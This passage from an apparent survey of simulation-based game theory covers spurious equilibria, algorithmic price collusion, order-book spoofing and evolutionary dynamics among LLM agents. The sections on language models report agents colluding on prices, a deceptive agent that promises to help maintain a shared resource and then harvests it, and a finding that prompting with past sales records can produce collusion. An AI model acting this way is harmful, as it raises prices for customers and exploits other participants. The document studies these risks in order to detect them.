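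The check against arbitrary mixtures matters because failing to find a better strategy proves little if the learner is weak. Wright also tried POMCP, a method that plans by simulating possible futures. In the busiest market it averaged 245, below the 382 a trader would get by acting at random. Someone who saw only that POMCP failed to beat the equilibrium could easily have taken the result as confirming it.

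In another test, the learner could choose whether to buy or sell instead of having a coin toss decide. Its payoff then exceeded the equilibrium payoff by 32% to 85%. Wright treats this as further evidence that the learner can find improvements, since the other traders couldn't choose. The result also shows that the equilibria depend on the simulator's coin-toss rule, so if real traders can choose their side, the reported mixtures are not equilibria for them.

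Wright's method starts from equilibria that somebody has already found, so it can't find the ones they missed. Wright acknowledges this and warns that overlooked equilibria with different outcomes could make a study's conclusions misleading.

### False equilibria from sampling error

Sampling error can create spurious equilibria even when no strategy is missing. These are equilibria of the empirical game but not of the true game, which here means the game with the same strategies but exact payoffs. Wellman and colleagues assess the empirical game's equilibria with two measures from information retrieval. Recall is the share of the true equilibria that also appear in the empirical game, so low recall means that a search for harm misses dangers. Precision is the share of the empirical game's equilibria that are true, so low precision means false alarms. If the true game has four equilibria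 and the empirical game has six, three of them true, then recall is 3/4 and precision is 3/6.

To see how sampling affects precision, they generated 100 random auctions with three bidders, four goods and three bidding fractions. They tested all 27 profiles in each auction, allowing a tolerance that depended on the number of runs. They found many spurious equilibria with 100 runs per profile, and steadily fewer as they increased the runs to 1,000.

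An analyst who knows how accurate the payoffs are can guarantee perfect recall. Suppose that every estimated payoff is within ε of its true value. Then

true equilibria ⊆ empirical 2ε-equilibria ⊆ true 4ε-equilibria

where ⊆ means "are all among". Areyan Viqueira, Greenwald and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Simulation-Based Games from Data*, set out to learn all the equilibria of a simulated game instead of just one, and later work credits them with this result.

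Regret is the difference between two payoffs, each of which can be off by ε, so the regret can be off by 2ε. A true equilibrium has zero regret, so its measured regret is at most 2ε. A profile with a measured regret of at most 2ε has a true regret of at most 4ε. These bounds also hold for mixtures, because averaging payoffs can't increase the largest error.

Suppose the two firms' estimated payoffs are accurate to within 0.5. The analyst should keep every profile with a measured regret of at most 1, which is sure to include both competition and collusion. It may also include the mismatched profile, in which one firm competes and the other colludes. Each firm could gain 2 by copying the other, so the true regret of this profile is 2. If the simulation puts the firms' current payoffs 0.5 too high and the payoffs from switching 0.5 too low, the measured regret is 1 and the analyst keeps the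 profile. This is a false alarm, but the true regret is within the limit of 4ε, which is 2 here. If the payoffs were accurate to within 0.4, the analyst would keep profiles with a measured regret of up to 0.8. The mismatched profile would be excluded because its measured regret would be at least 1.2.

To get perfect recall, the analyst has to find all the 2ε-equilibria of the empirical game, not just the one a solver returns. The result also covers only the strategies in the table, so it doesn't guarantee finding equilibria that involve a strategy the analyst left out, such as collusion.

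How quickly spurious equilibria disappear depends on the game. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (Cousins, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) counted approximate pure-strategy equilibria in eight types of randomly generated game. In random zero-sum games, each improvement in accuracy removed more of the spurious equilibria. In two other types, they all disappeared at once when the error fell below a certain level. An analyst studying such a game might see no benefit from extra simulation until that point.

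The equilibrium that a typical solver returns can also jump to a very different mixture when the payoffs barely change. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove this for two-player zero-sum games in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*. Their proof shrinks all the payoffs of a game towards zero. The equilibrium stays the same until every payoff is exactly zero, when every profile is an equilibrium and the solver picks one by its own tie-breaking rule. They also prove that if no payoff changes by more than δ, the sum of the two players' regrets at a fixed profile changes by at most 2δ. An analyst who gets different equilibria from two batches of simulations should therefore test each equilibrium in both payoff tables before deciding that the batches disagree.

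### Bootstrapping the regret

Guarantees based on the worst possible error can be too cautious to use. The survey illustrates this with an auction small enough to solve exactly. Two bidders compete for two goods, and each bids either 0.3 or 0.7 of each good's value to them. The authors estimated the payoff table from only 20 runs per profile. That table has one symmetric equilibrium, in which each bidder chooses 0.3 with probability 0.35.

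A standard formula gives 95% confidence that every payoff is accurate to within about 5.63. The equilibrium's true regret could then be as high as 11.26, a bound that is almost uninformative in a game whose payoffs span 28.

Bootstrapping gives a more useful estimate. For each profile, the authors drew 20 payoffs at random from the 20 they had recorded, allowing repeats, and averaged them. This produced a slightly different payoff table, in which the original equilibrium had a regret of 0.14. Across 50 tables made this way, its regret averaged 0.24, with a median of 0.16 and a 95th percentile of 0.72. Its true regret was 0.01.

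The true value was lower than most of the bootstrap estimates, which was somewhat lucky. Wiedenbeck and co-authors, who proposed the method in 2014, found that its estimates often matched the true regret well, but the method has no formal guarantee with so few runs. It can't account for a rare event that never occurred in the original 20 runs, because it only redraws from those runs. It also measures confidence in one equilibrium at a time. To study harm, the analyst could instead run the linear program on every redrawn table and count how often the worst outcome breaches the standard.

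### Bounding the worst outcome

Some measures of welfare are easy to estimate. If every payoff is accurate to within ε, then so is the average payoff in any profile. Cousins and colleagues prove that the highest and lowest averages across all profiles are also accurate to within ε. The profile that looks worst has a true average within 2ε of the lowest true average. The same bounds hold if welfare is measured by the payoff of the worst-off player.

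It does not hold for every measure. One exception is the geometric mean, which for two players is the square root of the product of their payoffs. If the payoffs are 0 and 4, the geometric mean is 0. If the simulation estimates the first payoff at 0.01, the geometric mean becomes 0.2, so its error is 20 times the error in the payoff.

The lowest welfare across all profiles may also be much lower than the welfare at any equilibrium. A search for harmful equilibria needs the lowest welfare at an equilibrium, and a tiny change in payoffs can make that value jump. Suppose a firm competing against a colluder gets 4 instead of 2. Collusion is still an equilibrium, because a firm that leaves it gains nothing. If the payoff is 4.01, leaving gains 0.01, competing becomes the better choice whatever the other firm does, and the customers' loss in the worst equilibrium drops from 6 to zero. Simulation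 can't reliably distinguish 4 from a number just above it. Cousins and colleagues conclude that no estimator of the price of anarchy is guaranteed to converge to the true value as the number of runs grows.

The analyst can still bound the harm by adding the 2ε tolerance to the linear program. The program normally requires that no player gains by departing from its signal. If it instead allows gains of up to 2ε, every equilibrium of the true game over the listed strategies satisfies its conditions. If the simulation also measures customers' losses to within ε, customers in any such equilibrium lose at most ε more than the largest loss the program finds.

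In the example with a payoff of 4.01, estimating payoffs to within 0.05 would keep collusion on the list and produce a reported loss of about 6. This is strictly a false alarm, because collusion is no longer an equilibrium. But each firm would gain only 0.01 by leaving, so it would probably stay if switching programs were even slightly costly.

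## Collusion and manipulation in simulated markets

In the previous section's example, two firms chose once between competing and colluding, and the assumed payoffs made collusion stable. In most markets, a firm can earn more for a while by undercutting a rival that charges a high price. But firms set prices repeatedly, which can make collusion stable despite this short-term gain.

### Why repeated pricing has collusive equilibria

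Most simulations of pricing algorithms use the same market. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. Customers tend to buy the cheaper product, but some prefer the dearer one and some buy neither. If the prices are p₁ and p₂, the first firm's share of all potential customers is

e^(8 − 4p₁) / (e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1)

and its profit is that share times (p₁ − 1). In the equilibrium of a single round, both firms charge about 1.47 and earn 0.22 each. They would earn the most together at about 1.92, with 0.34 each. But if one firm charges 1.92, the other can drop to about 1.66 and earn 0.41.

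Suppose each firm charges 1.92 until the other undercuts it, then charges 1.47 forever, and that profit one round later counts for 95% as much as profit now. Keeping the high price earns each firm 0.34 per round, which is worth 0.34/0.05, or about 6.8, in total. Undercutting earns 0.41 now and 0.22 in every later round, which is worth about 4.6 in total. Neither firm gains by undercutting, so the high price is an equilibrium. It remains one unless profit one round later counts for less than about 40% of profit now. The threat to charge 1.47 forever is credible because 1.47 is a firm's best price when its rival also charges 1.47.

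Charging 1.47 in every round, whatever the other firm does, is also an equilibrium, and there are many others in between. James Friedman's 1971 version of the folk theorem shows that in repeated games generally, sufficiently patient players can sustain any achievable combination of payoffs that gives each of them more than the one-round equilibrium does. We therefore can't infer much about the price from knowing only that firms will reach some equilibrium of the repeated game.

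Researchers measure where the firms end up with the collusion index:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0% if each firm earns the competitive profit of 0.22, 50% if each earns 0.28, and 100% if each earns the monopoly profit of 0.34. It doesn't measure customers' losses, which are larger than the firms' gains. By the standard formula for this type of demand, going from 0% to 100% costs customers about 0.39 per round and raises the two firms' combined profit by 0.23.

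### Do learning programs collude?

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and co-authors put two Q-learning programs in this market. Each program could choose from 15 prices and stored both firms' last prices, which makes 225 possible situations. For each price in each situation, it kept an estimate of long-run profit, and it updated one estimate per round. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to collude. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) reports that the programs typically ended up with an index of roughly 70%.

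Critics objected that the algorithms took too long to converge. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) puts convergence at around 1.5 million rounds, which is more than 40 years if prices change every 15 minutes. Critics also pointed out that both firms used the same algorithm with the same settings, which could itself be a form of coordination, and that a rational firm might earn more with a different algorithm.

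Newer algorithms weaken the objection about time. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used soft actor-critic, a method in which neural networks apply what they learn about one price to similar prices. After 50,000 rounds, the index averaged about 30% over 100 runs. Frick then made one firm undercut the other for a single round. This was unprofitable in 36% of tests, and in the rest the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent.

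Neither figure proves collusion on its own. Frick calculates that choosing prices uniformly at random gives an index of 40%, so programs that have learned badly could produce an average of 30%. Undercutting was also unprofitable in 41% of tests after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive levels and there was little to undercut. The stronger evidence is that some programs both kept prices high and punished a rival for cutting its price. But the test covers only a one-round price cut, not a switch to a different program.

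In theory, the choice of program matters a great deal. Nisan and Zerah study learners that rarely use an action once another would have done better in nearly every past round. In this market, such learners drop the highest prices one after another as each becomes dominated, like the higher bidding fractions in the auction with three bidders. They prove that two such learners almost always end up within two price steps of the competitive price. Q-learning is not in this class because it counts future profit, so it can learn that a price cut leads to a price war later.

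Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, reach the opposite result for a different learner, in a market where firms choose quantities. Each firm tests its beliefs about its rivals, and it experiments more when it expects to earn less. The firm that earns the least is the most likely to disturb the current outcome, so play tends to settle where the lowest-earning firm earns as much as possible. Every outcome that persists in the long run is collusive if the firms are patient, remember enough and observe one another accurately enough, and if the learning settings are suitable.

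Both theorems take the learning rule as given, but firms choose their pricing programs. Whether a firm would choose one that colludes depends on the meta-game in which the programs are the strategies.

### Pricing programs as moves in a meta-game

Luo and colleagues built this meta-game for programs that have finished training and then face an opponent they did not train against. They first ran 500 training games between pairs of Q-learning programs, which produced 1,000 pricing policies.

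They then sorted the policies by two measures. Cooperativeness is how much a policy earns with its training partner, averaged over all starting prices. Robustness is how much it earns against a rival that plays the best response to it. In their prisoner's dilemma example, a program that always cooperates scores 57.8 with tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, but only 11.6 against the best response to it, which takes advantage of its cooperation. Tit-for-tat scores 60.2 against the best response to it, because that response is to cooperate.

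"Colluding" policies were in the top third for cooperativeness but the bottom third for robustness, and "robust colluding" policies were in the top third for both. "Less colluding" policies were in the bottom third for cooperativeness and the middle third for robustness. A fourth group started from random values. The researchers combined these groups with learning rates of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005, which determine how far each new result shifts a program's estimates. They dropped some weak combinations, which left ten strategies.

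To fill in the payoff table, they drew a policy from each group and had every pair play for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. They redrew any pair that had trained together. Each table entry averages 4,000 runs.

When both firms had a cost of 1, the table had a pure equilibrium in which both used a colluding policy with the fastest learning rate, and the index was about 70%. In a mixed equilibrium, firms chose that strategy about half the time and robust colluders otherwise, and the index was around 50%. So a firm can have good reason to choose a program that ends up colluding, even if that program meets one it has never trained with.

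The table below converts rounded average payoffs from several of the meta-games to the index, so its figures are approximate. They imply somewhat less collusion, presumably because the averages include the rounds spent learning.

| Meta-game | Strategies used in equilibrium | Index from average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, equal costs of 1 | Colluding, fast learning | 50% |
| The same, but only 3,000 rounds | Mostly robust colluding, slow learning | 20% |
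| The same with 10,000 rounds, and pessimistic programs allowed | Robust colluding, fast or medium learning | 25% |
| Q-learning, costs of 1 and 0.8 | Less colluding for the cheaper firm, mostly robust colluding for the other | 27% |
| Upper confidence bound, equal costs | Colluding or robust colluding | 67% |
| Language models, equal costs | Two combinations of prompt and history | 75% |

The third row shows that the result depends heavily on which strategies are included. In the first game, every program's initial profit estimates were set at the level of full collusion. Luo and colleagues then added versions with initial estimates halfway between competitive and monopoly profits. These versions were slower to abandon a cautious policy, and the new equilibrium contained only them. The index fell by about half, even though all the programs from the earlier equilibrium were still available.

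The payoff differences between strategies are also small. Against a colluding policy with fast learning, some robust colluders earn 0.28, the same to two decimal places as another copy of that policy would. In a follow-up with learning rates between 0.3 and 0.7, robust colluders replaced the colluding policies in the equilibria, with an index of around 40%. The analysis therefore predicts some collusion more reliably than it predicts which program firms will use.

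### When one firm has lower costs

When the firms had costs of 1 and 0.8, the lower-cost firm nearly always chose a less collusive policy that barely learned. This firm has more to gain from undercutting because it makes a good margin even at a low price. The other firm chose a slow-learning robust colluder about three-quarters of the time, to avoid being exploited. Luo and colleagues conclude that collusion no longer persists, though payoffs were still about a quarter of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

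Calvano and co-authors reported an index of 75.9% when one firm's cost was twice the other's and both used the same algorithm with the same settings. The comparison isn't exact, because their programs learned together until they converged, while those in the meta-game hadn't learned together before and had only 10,000 rounds. But programs in the meta-game colluded more under those same conditions when both firms had a cost of 1, so the cost difference seems to matter once firms can choose their programs.

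### Upper confidence bounds and language models

A repeat of the analysis used an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, which scores each price by its average profit so far, plus a bonus if it has rarely been tried, and picks the price with the highest score. These programs colluded more than the Q-learners but were easier to exploit. When firms could also choose an untrained Q-learner, one of the weakest strategies in the Q-learning game, they chose it 48% of the time in the mixed equilibrium.

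For language models, the researchers used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, and varied two parts of the prompt that a firm could easily control. One was the record of past play, which was either empty or came from games against a copy of the model, a robust Q-learning policy or tit-for-tat. The other was the advice, which was either absent, a warning that the rival might learn to play a best response, or a suggestion to predict the rival's strategy and respond to it. They chose six combinations for the meta-game. They allowed only four prices, and each pair played 50 rounds in each of 40 runs.

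Two combinations appeared in equilibrium. One had a record of play against tit-for-tat and advice to predict the rival, and the other had a record of play against the robust Q-learner and no advice. Luo and colleagues report two pure equilibria. Judging by the average payoffs, the firms use different combinations in both, and the equilibria differ only in which firm uses which. Each firm then earns 0.31, compared with 0.29 or 0.30 if both use the same combination. With so few runs, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could easily be noise, but the payoffs in all of these pairings are well above the competitive level of 0.22.

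With no record and no advice, the same model charged the competitive price unless the game began at high prices. An earlier study by Fish and co-authors had found collusion with a similar prompt, but Luo and colleagues couldn't replicate it because the older models were no longer available. When given the combination with the tit-for-tat record, the model could restore high prices after a long period of competition by offering them until some rivals followed. A firm might therefore get a colluding agent just by including old sales records in the agent's prompt.

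The meta-games have only two firms, and each knows the other's cost. With more firms, an undercutter could take customers from several rivals at once, so the two-firm results may not carry over. Apart from one added Q-learner, the programs in each game all came from the same type of algorithm. Luo and colleagues chose the strategies in advance, whereas PSRO would have trained new ones against the equilibria, so a program trained to exploit the colluders might still break those equilibria. The agents also could not send messages, and messaging could make price fixing easier.

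### Spoofing

In market manipulation, unlike collusion, one agent profits by misleading the others. Spoofing means placing large orders to buy or sell and cancelling them before anyone can accept them. The orders appear in the order book, the public list of open offers, and other traders may mistake them for real demand. The United States banned spoofing in 2010.

In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021) studied spoofing in a simulated stock market, a continuous double auction like the one in Wright's study. The ordinary traders could choose from 11 strategies. Seven ignored the order book and bid according to the trader's own estimate of the stock's value. The other four were learning strategies, which used recent orders to estimate how likely an offer at each price was to succeed. The spoofer kept a fake order for 200 shares just below the best genuine bid and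 moved it whenever that bid changed. Without a spoofer, the book held only about 12 orders on each side in the smaller market and 30 in the larger one.

The researchers varied how much the stock's value fluctuated, how accurately traders could observe it, and whether there were 28 or 65 traders. This gave 18 market settings, and they analysed each with and without a spoofer, for 36 games in all. They approximated each market with a game of four or five players.

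Without a spoofer, learning traders appeared in at least one equilibrium in 16 of the 18 settings. Markets that allowed the learning strategies generally had prices closer to the stock's underlying value and larger total gains from trade. But learning traders are the only ones a spoofer can mislead directly.

Wang and colleagues measured the direct effect of spoofing by holding the traders' strategies fixed and running each market twice under otherwise identical conditions, once with a spoofer and once without. Prices rose after the spoofer arrived. In the markets with 28 traders, the learning traders lost 184 in total on average while the others gained 19, a net loss of about 1% of the gains from trade. The manipulator benefited little. Buying a share and reselling it later earned an average of 206.1 with spoofing and 201.8 without.

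The traders could choose new strategies in response to the spoofing. Fewer of them used the order book in most of the 18 settings, but traders who learned from it still appeared in at least one equilibrium in 14. In one of the calmest markets, the share of these traders fell from around 90% to 78%. Some traders kept using the order book despite the spoofing because it was still profitable. Spoofing usually lowered the gains from trade, although the effect was unclear in some larger markets where traders could barely observe the stock's value.

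Wang and colleagues also tested a market rule that hid the best one or two price levels of the order book. This makes it harder to place a convincing fake order, but it also hides useful information. In two of the three markets, traders were better off than with a fully visible book and a spoofer. In the third, where the stock's value fluctuated most, hiding even one level did more harm than good.

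Letting learning traders ignore orders at a chosen price level also helped, and spoofing no longer significantly reduced the gains from trade. Part of the harm in the original games therefore arose because they left out this strategy, which real traders might adopt on their own.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in simulations that spoofing is much less profitable, and less harmful to others, in markets with many outstanding orders. The spoofer in the 36 games followed a fixed script, but Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024) argue in *Spoofing and Manipulating* that learning algorithms can come to manipulate an order book even if nobody intends them to.

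### What observation alone would miss

The pricing programs that collude most in simulation may not be the ones independent firms would use. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, Q-learning programs that had trained together had collusion scores over 80% with little or no further learning, and untrained Q-learners reached about 65% against each other. But most of the trained policies could exploit an untrained learner, so a firm using an untrained learner would do better to replace it. Independent firms also wouldn't normally train their programs together. Luo and colleagues suggest that collusion with so little adaptation could help investigators identify firms that coordinated beforehand.

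In the spoofing study, a simulation that held traders' strategies fixed would have understated the harm in some markets. One setting with 28 traders had two equilibria without a spoofer. In one, 58% of traders used the order book and the gains from trade were 17,947. In the other, nobody used it and the gains were 16,693. With a spoofer, the search found only an equilibrium in which nobody used the order book, with gains of 16,774. That is 6.5% less than in the better of the original equilibria, a loss several times the average direct loss of about 1%. Most of the damage in this market would come from traders who stop relying on the order book.

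## Bad outcomes that populations move towards

In the spoofing study, one market had two equilibria without a spoofer, and the gains from trade were about 7% higher in one than in the other. A regret test doesn't show which one traders would reach. When many people use AI agents, the equilibrium they reach probably depends on how users choose their agents. Someone who hears that another user's agent earns more may switch to the same model or copy its instructions. Evolutionary game theory studies where this kind of copying leads. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) raises the concern that if deceptive strategies keep outcompeting cooperative ones, deployed agents could drift towards exploitation whatever their original goals.

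### Copying what pays

The standard model of this process is replicator dynamics. It assumes a population so large that only the share using each strategy matters. Let xᵢ be the share using strategy i, fᵢ the average payoff of that strategy against the current population, and f̄ the average payoff of the whole population. Then

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

so a strategy spreads when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. The equation comes from biology, where successful strategies leave more offspring, but copying leads to it too. Suppose each user occasionally compares results with a random other user and, if the other earns more, switches with a probability proportional to the gap. The net flow from strategy j to strategy i is then proportional to xᵢxⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ). Adding up these flows over every j gives the replicator equation, apart from a constant that sets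 the speed. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) cites field experiments in which behaviour spread from person to person, but notes that none of them tested this particular copying rule.

In an example prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If half the population cooperates, cooperators earn 1.5 on average, defectors earn 3, and the overall average is 2.25. To simulate one step, Wellman and colleagues multiply each strategy's share of the population by 1 + step size × (strategy's payoff − average payoff). With a step size of 0.1, the share of cooperators falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.075) = 0.4625 and the share of defectors rises to 0.5375.

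After this step, the population's average payoff has dropped from 2.25 to 2.17. Defectors still earn more than cooperators, by 1 + x when a share x cooperates. Users copy others who are doing better, so defection keeps spreading until almost everyone defects and earns 1.

### Stability and starting points

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a small group using any other strategy can't spread through a population that uses it. Write f(a, b) for the payoff of strategy a against strategy b. Then s is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative t,

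- f(s, s) > f(t, s), or
- f(s, s) = f(t, s) and f(s, t) > f(t, t).

The first condition is usually enough, because a small group of newcomers mostly meets users of s. If the two strategies do equally well against s, the outcome depends on the newcomers' rare meetings with each other.

Every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium when everyone uses it, but some Nash equilibria are not evolutionarily stable, such as the one in which both drivers toss coins. Always going left does as well as tossing a coin against a coin-tosser, but against a driver who always goes left it earns 1, while tossing a coin earns 0.5. A few drivers who always go left can therefore spread through a population of coin-tossers. Requiring evolutionary stability rules out this bad equilibrium but not defection in the prisoner's dilemma, where a defector earns 1 against a defector and a cooperator earns 0.

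A game can have several evolutionarily stable strategies, and the starting shares then determine which one the population reaches. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which the population moves to it. Suppose that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma from *CoopEval*, where the probability of another round is 0.8, some users defect in every round and the rest cooperate until their partner defects. Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 10 points and defecting 7, as before. Against a defector, cooperating earns 4 and defecting 5. If a share x of users are cooperators, cooperating earns 4 + 6x on average and defecting earns 5 + 2x, which are equal when x is 1/4. The basin of attraction of cooperation therefore contains every starting point with more than a quarter cooperators, and defection takes over if there are fewer.

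If the probability of meeting again is 0.6 instead, cooperating earns 1.5 + 3.5x and defecting earns 2.5 + 2x. Both strategies are still stable, but cooperation now spreads only if more than two-thirds of the population starts out cooperating. The basin of the bad equilibrium has therefore grown from a quarter of the possible starting shares to two-thirds, which an analyst who listed only the stable equilibria would miss.

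### Long-run frequency in α-Rank

With three or four strategies, an analyst can draw the basins on a chart. With dozens, this is impractical. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, proposed a method that can handle many strategies and several players:

1. Estimate the payoff table from simulations or recorded games.
2. Imagine a population of m users for each player's position, with everyone in a population using the same strategy. Let one user try a different strategy.
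3. Calculate the chance that the new strategy takes over its population. Users compare payoffs in pairs, and a user copies the other with probability 1/(1 + e^(−αd)), where d is the other's payoff minus the user's own and α sets how strongly payoffs matter. If the new strategy earns D more than the old one, its chance of taking over is (1 − e^(−αD))/(1 − e^(−mαD)), or 1/m if D is zero.
4. Use these chances as the probabilities of moving from one profile to another, and calculate the share of time the process spends at each profile in the long run. This share is the profile's score.
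5. Repeat with larger values of α until the ranking stops changing.

The method assumes that new strategies appear so rarely that each one takes over or dies out before the next arrives.

The score measures how much time the process spends at an outcome, regardless of the harm done there. Suppose the two firms that choose between competing and colluding are modelled with 50 users in each population and an α of 0.1. If both firms compete or both collude, a firm that switches alone loses 2, and the switch has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of taking over its population. If one competes and the other colludes, either gains 2 by matching the other, and the switch has an 18% chance of taking over. The process therefore spends about half its time at each of the two equilibria, so both score about 50%, although customers lose nothing when both firms compete and 6 when both collude.

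The customers' loss doesn't affect the score because users copy strategies according to what firms earn. If joint collusion paid each firm 5 instead of 4, it would be harder to leave, and its score would rise to about 99%. The most harmful profile can therefore rank first. To estimate harm, an analyst has to measure the loss at each profile separately and can then average the losses, using the scores as weights. With the original payoffs, the average loss is about 3.

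Omidshafiei and colleagues present α-Rank as descriptive, meaning that it shows which strategies persist without recommending any. For example, in a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, the Nash equilibrium uses the three strategies with probabilities 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, but α-Rank gives each a third because each can be displaced by the next in the cycle. The scores don't depend on the starting point, so the analyst doesn't have to choose among equilibria, but they can mislead over the lifetime of a product. If each new strategy has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of moving the population, firms that start out colluding will probably still be colluding long after the period the analyst wants to forecast.

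### Hundreds of agents written as code

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated users of AI assistants copying one another. They had in mind situations such as many assistants sharing an online service that slows down for everyone when too many use it heavily. The assistants can't identify or contact one another, and they act too often for users to approve each decision.

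The researchers asked three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) for either a "collective" or a "selfish" strategy, using four synonyms for each attitude. Each model described a strategy in words and then turned the description into a program. This produced 512 programs for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total.

In all three games, each player chooses between two actions in each of 20 rounds and sees only how many others cooperated. The first is the public goods game described earlier. In the collective-risk game, a player either keeps a unit worth 1 or gives it up, and everyone gets 2 if at least half the players give theirs up. In the common-pool game, players harvest a shared stock. If all show restraint, the stock regrows fully, but if all harvest intensively in the first round, nothing is left for later rounds.

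The researchers first tested each model's programs against one another in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, with varying proportions of collective and selfish programs. No model was best in every game:

- **Public goods.** Gemini's programs did well even when all of them were selfish. Welfare collapsed for Claude and GPT when the collective share fell to around 40%, and groups with mostly selfish GPT programs came close to the worst possible result.
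- **Collective risk.** Claude needed a collective share of about 40% for high welfare, GPT about 45% and Gemini about 50%. Groups with more collective programs than that wasted contributions.
- **Common pool.** Gemini did well with any proportions in groups of four. In groups of 64, even its collective programs reached only half of the possible welfare, while those of Claude and GPT did well at every group size.

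The attitude in the prompt therefore only roughly predicted behaviour. When the researchers ran the public goods programs through all 5,461 possible histories of a shorter four-player game, Gemini's collective programs cooperated 39% of the time, compared with 68% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's.

The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with one of the six combinations of model and attitude. In each generation, the users played in random groups until everyone had played four games. Each user then compared payoffs with another random user and decided whether to copy that user's model and attitude, using the same rule as α-Rank. A user who switched got a new program from the matching set, since people can share their settings but seldom know exactly what their assistant does. Each model or attitude also had a 0.25% chance of changing at random. The researchers ran the simulation 100 times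 for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations per run, and averaged the last 100 generations. They used groups of 4 and 64, and tested groups of 256 only in the earlier test.

In the table, 0% welfare is the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
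| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

In groups of 64, selfish users became a large majority in every game. GPT with selfish instructions was chosen by 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the collective risk game. In the common pool game, the most common choice was Claude with selfish instructions, at 38%.

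In the collective risk game, the simulated population's welfare of 23% is no better than the 24% a group of 64 gets when nobody contributes. The lowest total in that game comes when the group falls one contribution short, because almost half the players have then given up their unit for nothing.

Copying in these simulations is fairly random. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and even with the largest possible gap, the worse-off user copies the better-off one only 73% of the time, while the better-off user copies the worse-off one 27% of the time. Welfare in groups of 64 was 1%, 24% and 8% in the three games when the researchers made copying four times as sensitive to payoffs, and 19%, 26% and 24% when they made it a quarter as sensitive. Groups of four did much better in every version.

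### Why small groups did better

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection protects cooperation in small groups. If half of all users choose collective instructions, about one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of collective users. These groups can do so well that others copy their members, even if collective users earn less than selfish ones in mixed groups. In groups of 64, an all-collective group almost never forms by chance. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Celiktemel and co-authors that supports the general idea. In that study, prompts evolved towards defection when selection acted on individuals but stayed cooperative when it acted on groups.

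However, two robustness checks by Willis and colleagues suggest that lucky groupings are not the main cause. In one, users played 16 games per generation instead of four, which makes it much less likely that a collective user meets only others like itself. Welfare in groups of four fell only from 65% to 63% in public goods and from 91% to 90% in the common pool. In the other, more sensitive copying cut the share of collective users in the common pool from 56% to 12%, yet welfare rose to 94%. Gemini with selfish instructions had come to dominate the population, and its programs manage the stock well in small groups.

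Part of the explanation may be that a player in a small group gains less by keeping its unit, as the public goods payoffs showed. This difference doesn't depend on which users meet.

### From the simulation to deployed agents

The simulation is too simple to show that large numbers of deployed assistants will behave this badly. It has only two actions, no communication, and programs that nobody revises during a game. The models are small and run at low reasoning effort, and users care only about payoffs. Some of these simplifications could make the results too pessimistic, but removing them doesn't reliably improve the outcomes.

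Communication can make bad outcomes more or less likely. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had copies of one small model, Gemma-3-12B, play as neutral, benevolent or deceptive agents. They estimated the payoffs between the three types in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with occasional mistakes, then applied replicator dynamics. Without messages, the population could end up with different types depending on its starting mix. With messages, most of the resampled payoff tables led to a population of benevolent agents, and deceptive agents died out. The benevolent agents could explain a mistake and return to cooperation.

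In a public goods game with four players, messages helped the deceiver instead. One deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round without messages and 7.13 with them, while each benevolent agent's earnings fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceiver often promised to help maintain the shared resource and then harvested it. In the two-player game, a cooperator could stop cooperating with a liar, but in this game the others couldn't exclude the deceiver from the resource they maintained.

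Huynh and colleagues removed two other simplifications by having five commercial models directly choose their contribution each round from three amounts. Six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to put a total of 120 into a pool. If they fall short, they risk losing everything they kept. The researchers then applied a selection process much like α-Rank's to the measured payoffs.

When the whole population consisted of one group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which often contributed nothing in the last round. Suppose five players contribute 20 each and the sixth contributes 18, leaving the pool 2 short. With a 90% risk of loss, the sixth player can expect to keep 2.2 and the others 2 each. The sixth player does better than the others, so they copy it, even though all six would have kept 20 if it had contributed 2 more. In a population of 30, users can also copy members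 of groups that succeeded, and at moderate and high risk selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributes exactly its share. The favoured model changed at a population of seven or eight.

Huynh and colleagues kept the group size at six and changed only the size of the population, so their result is consistent with the finding that larger groups do worse. The number of agents in each interaction and the number of users available to copy can therefore have opposite effects. Their result also depends on which models are included, since removing one could change the winner.

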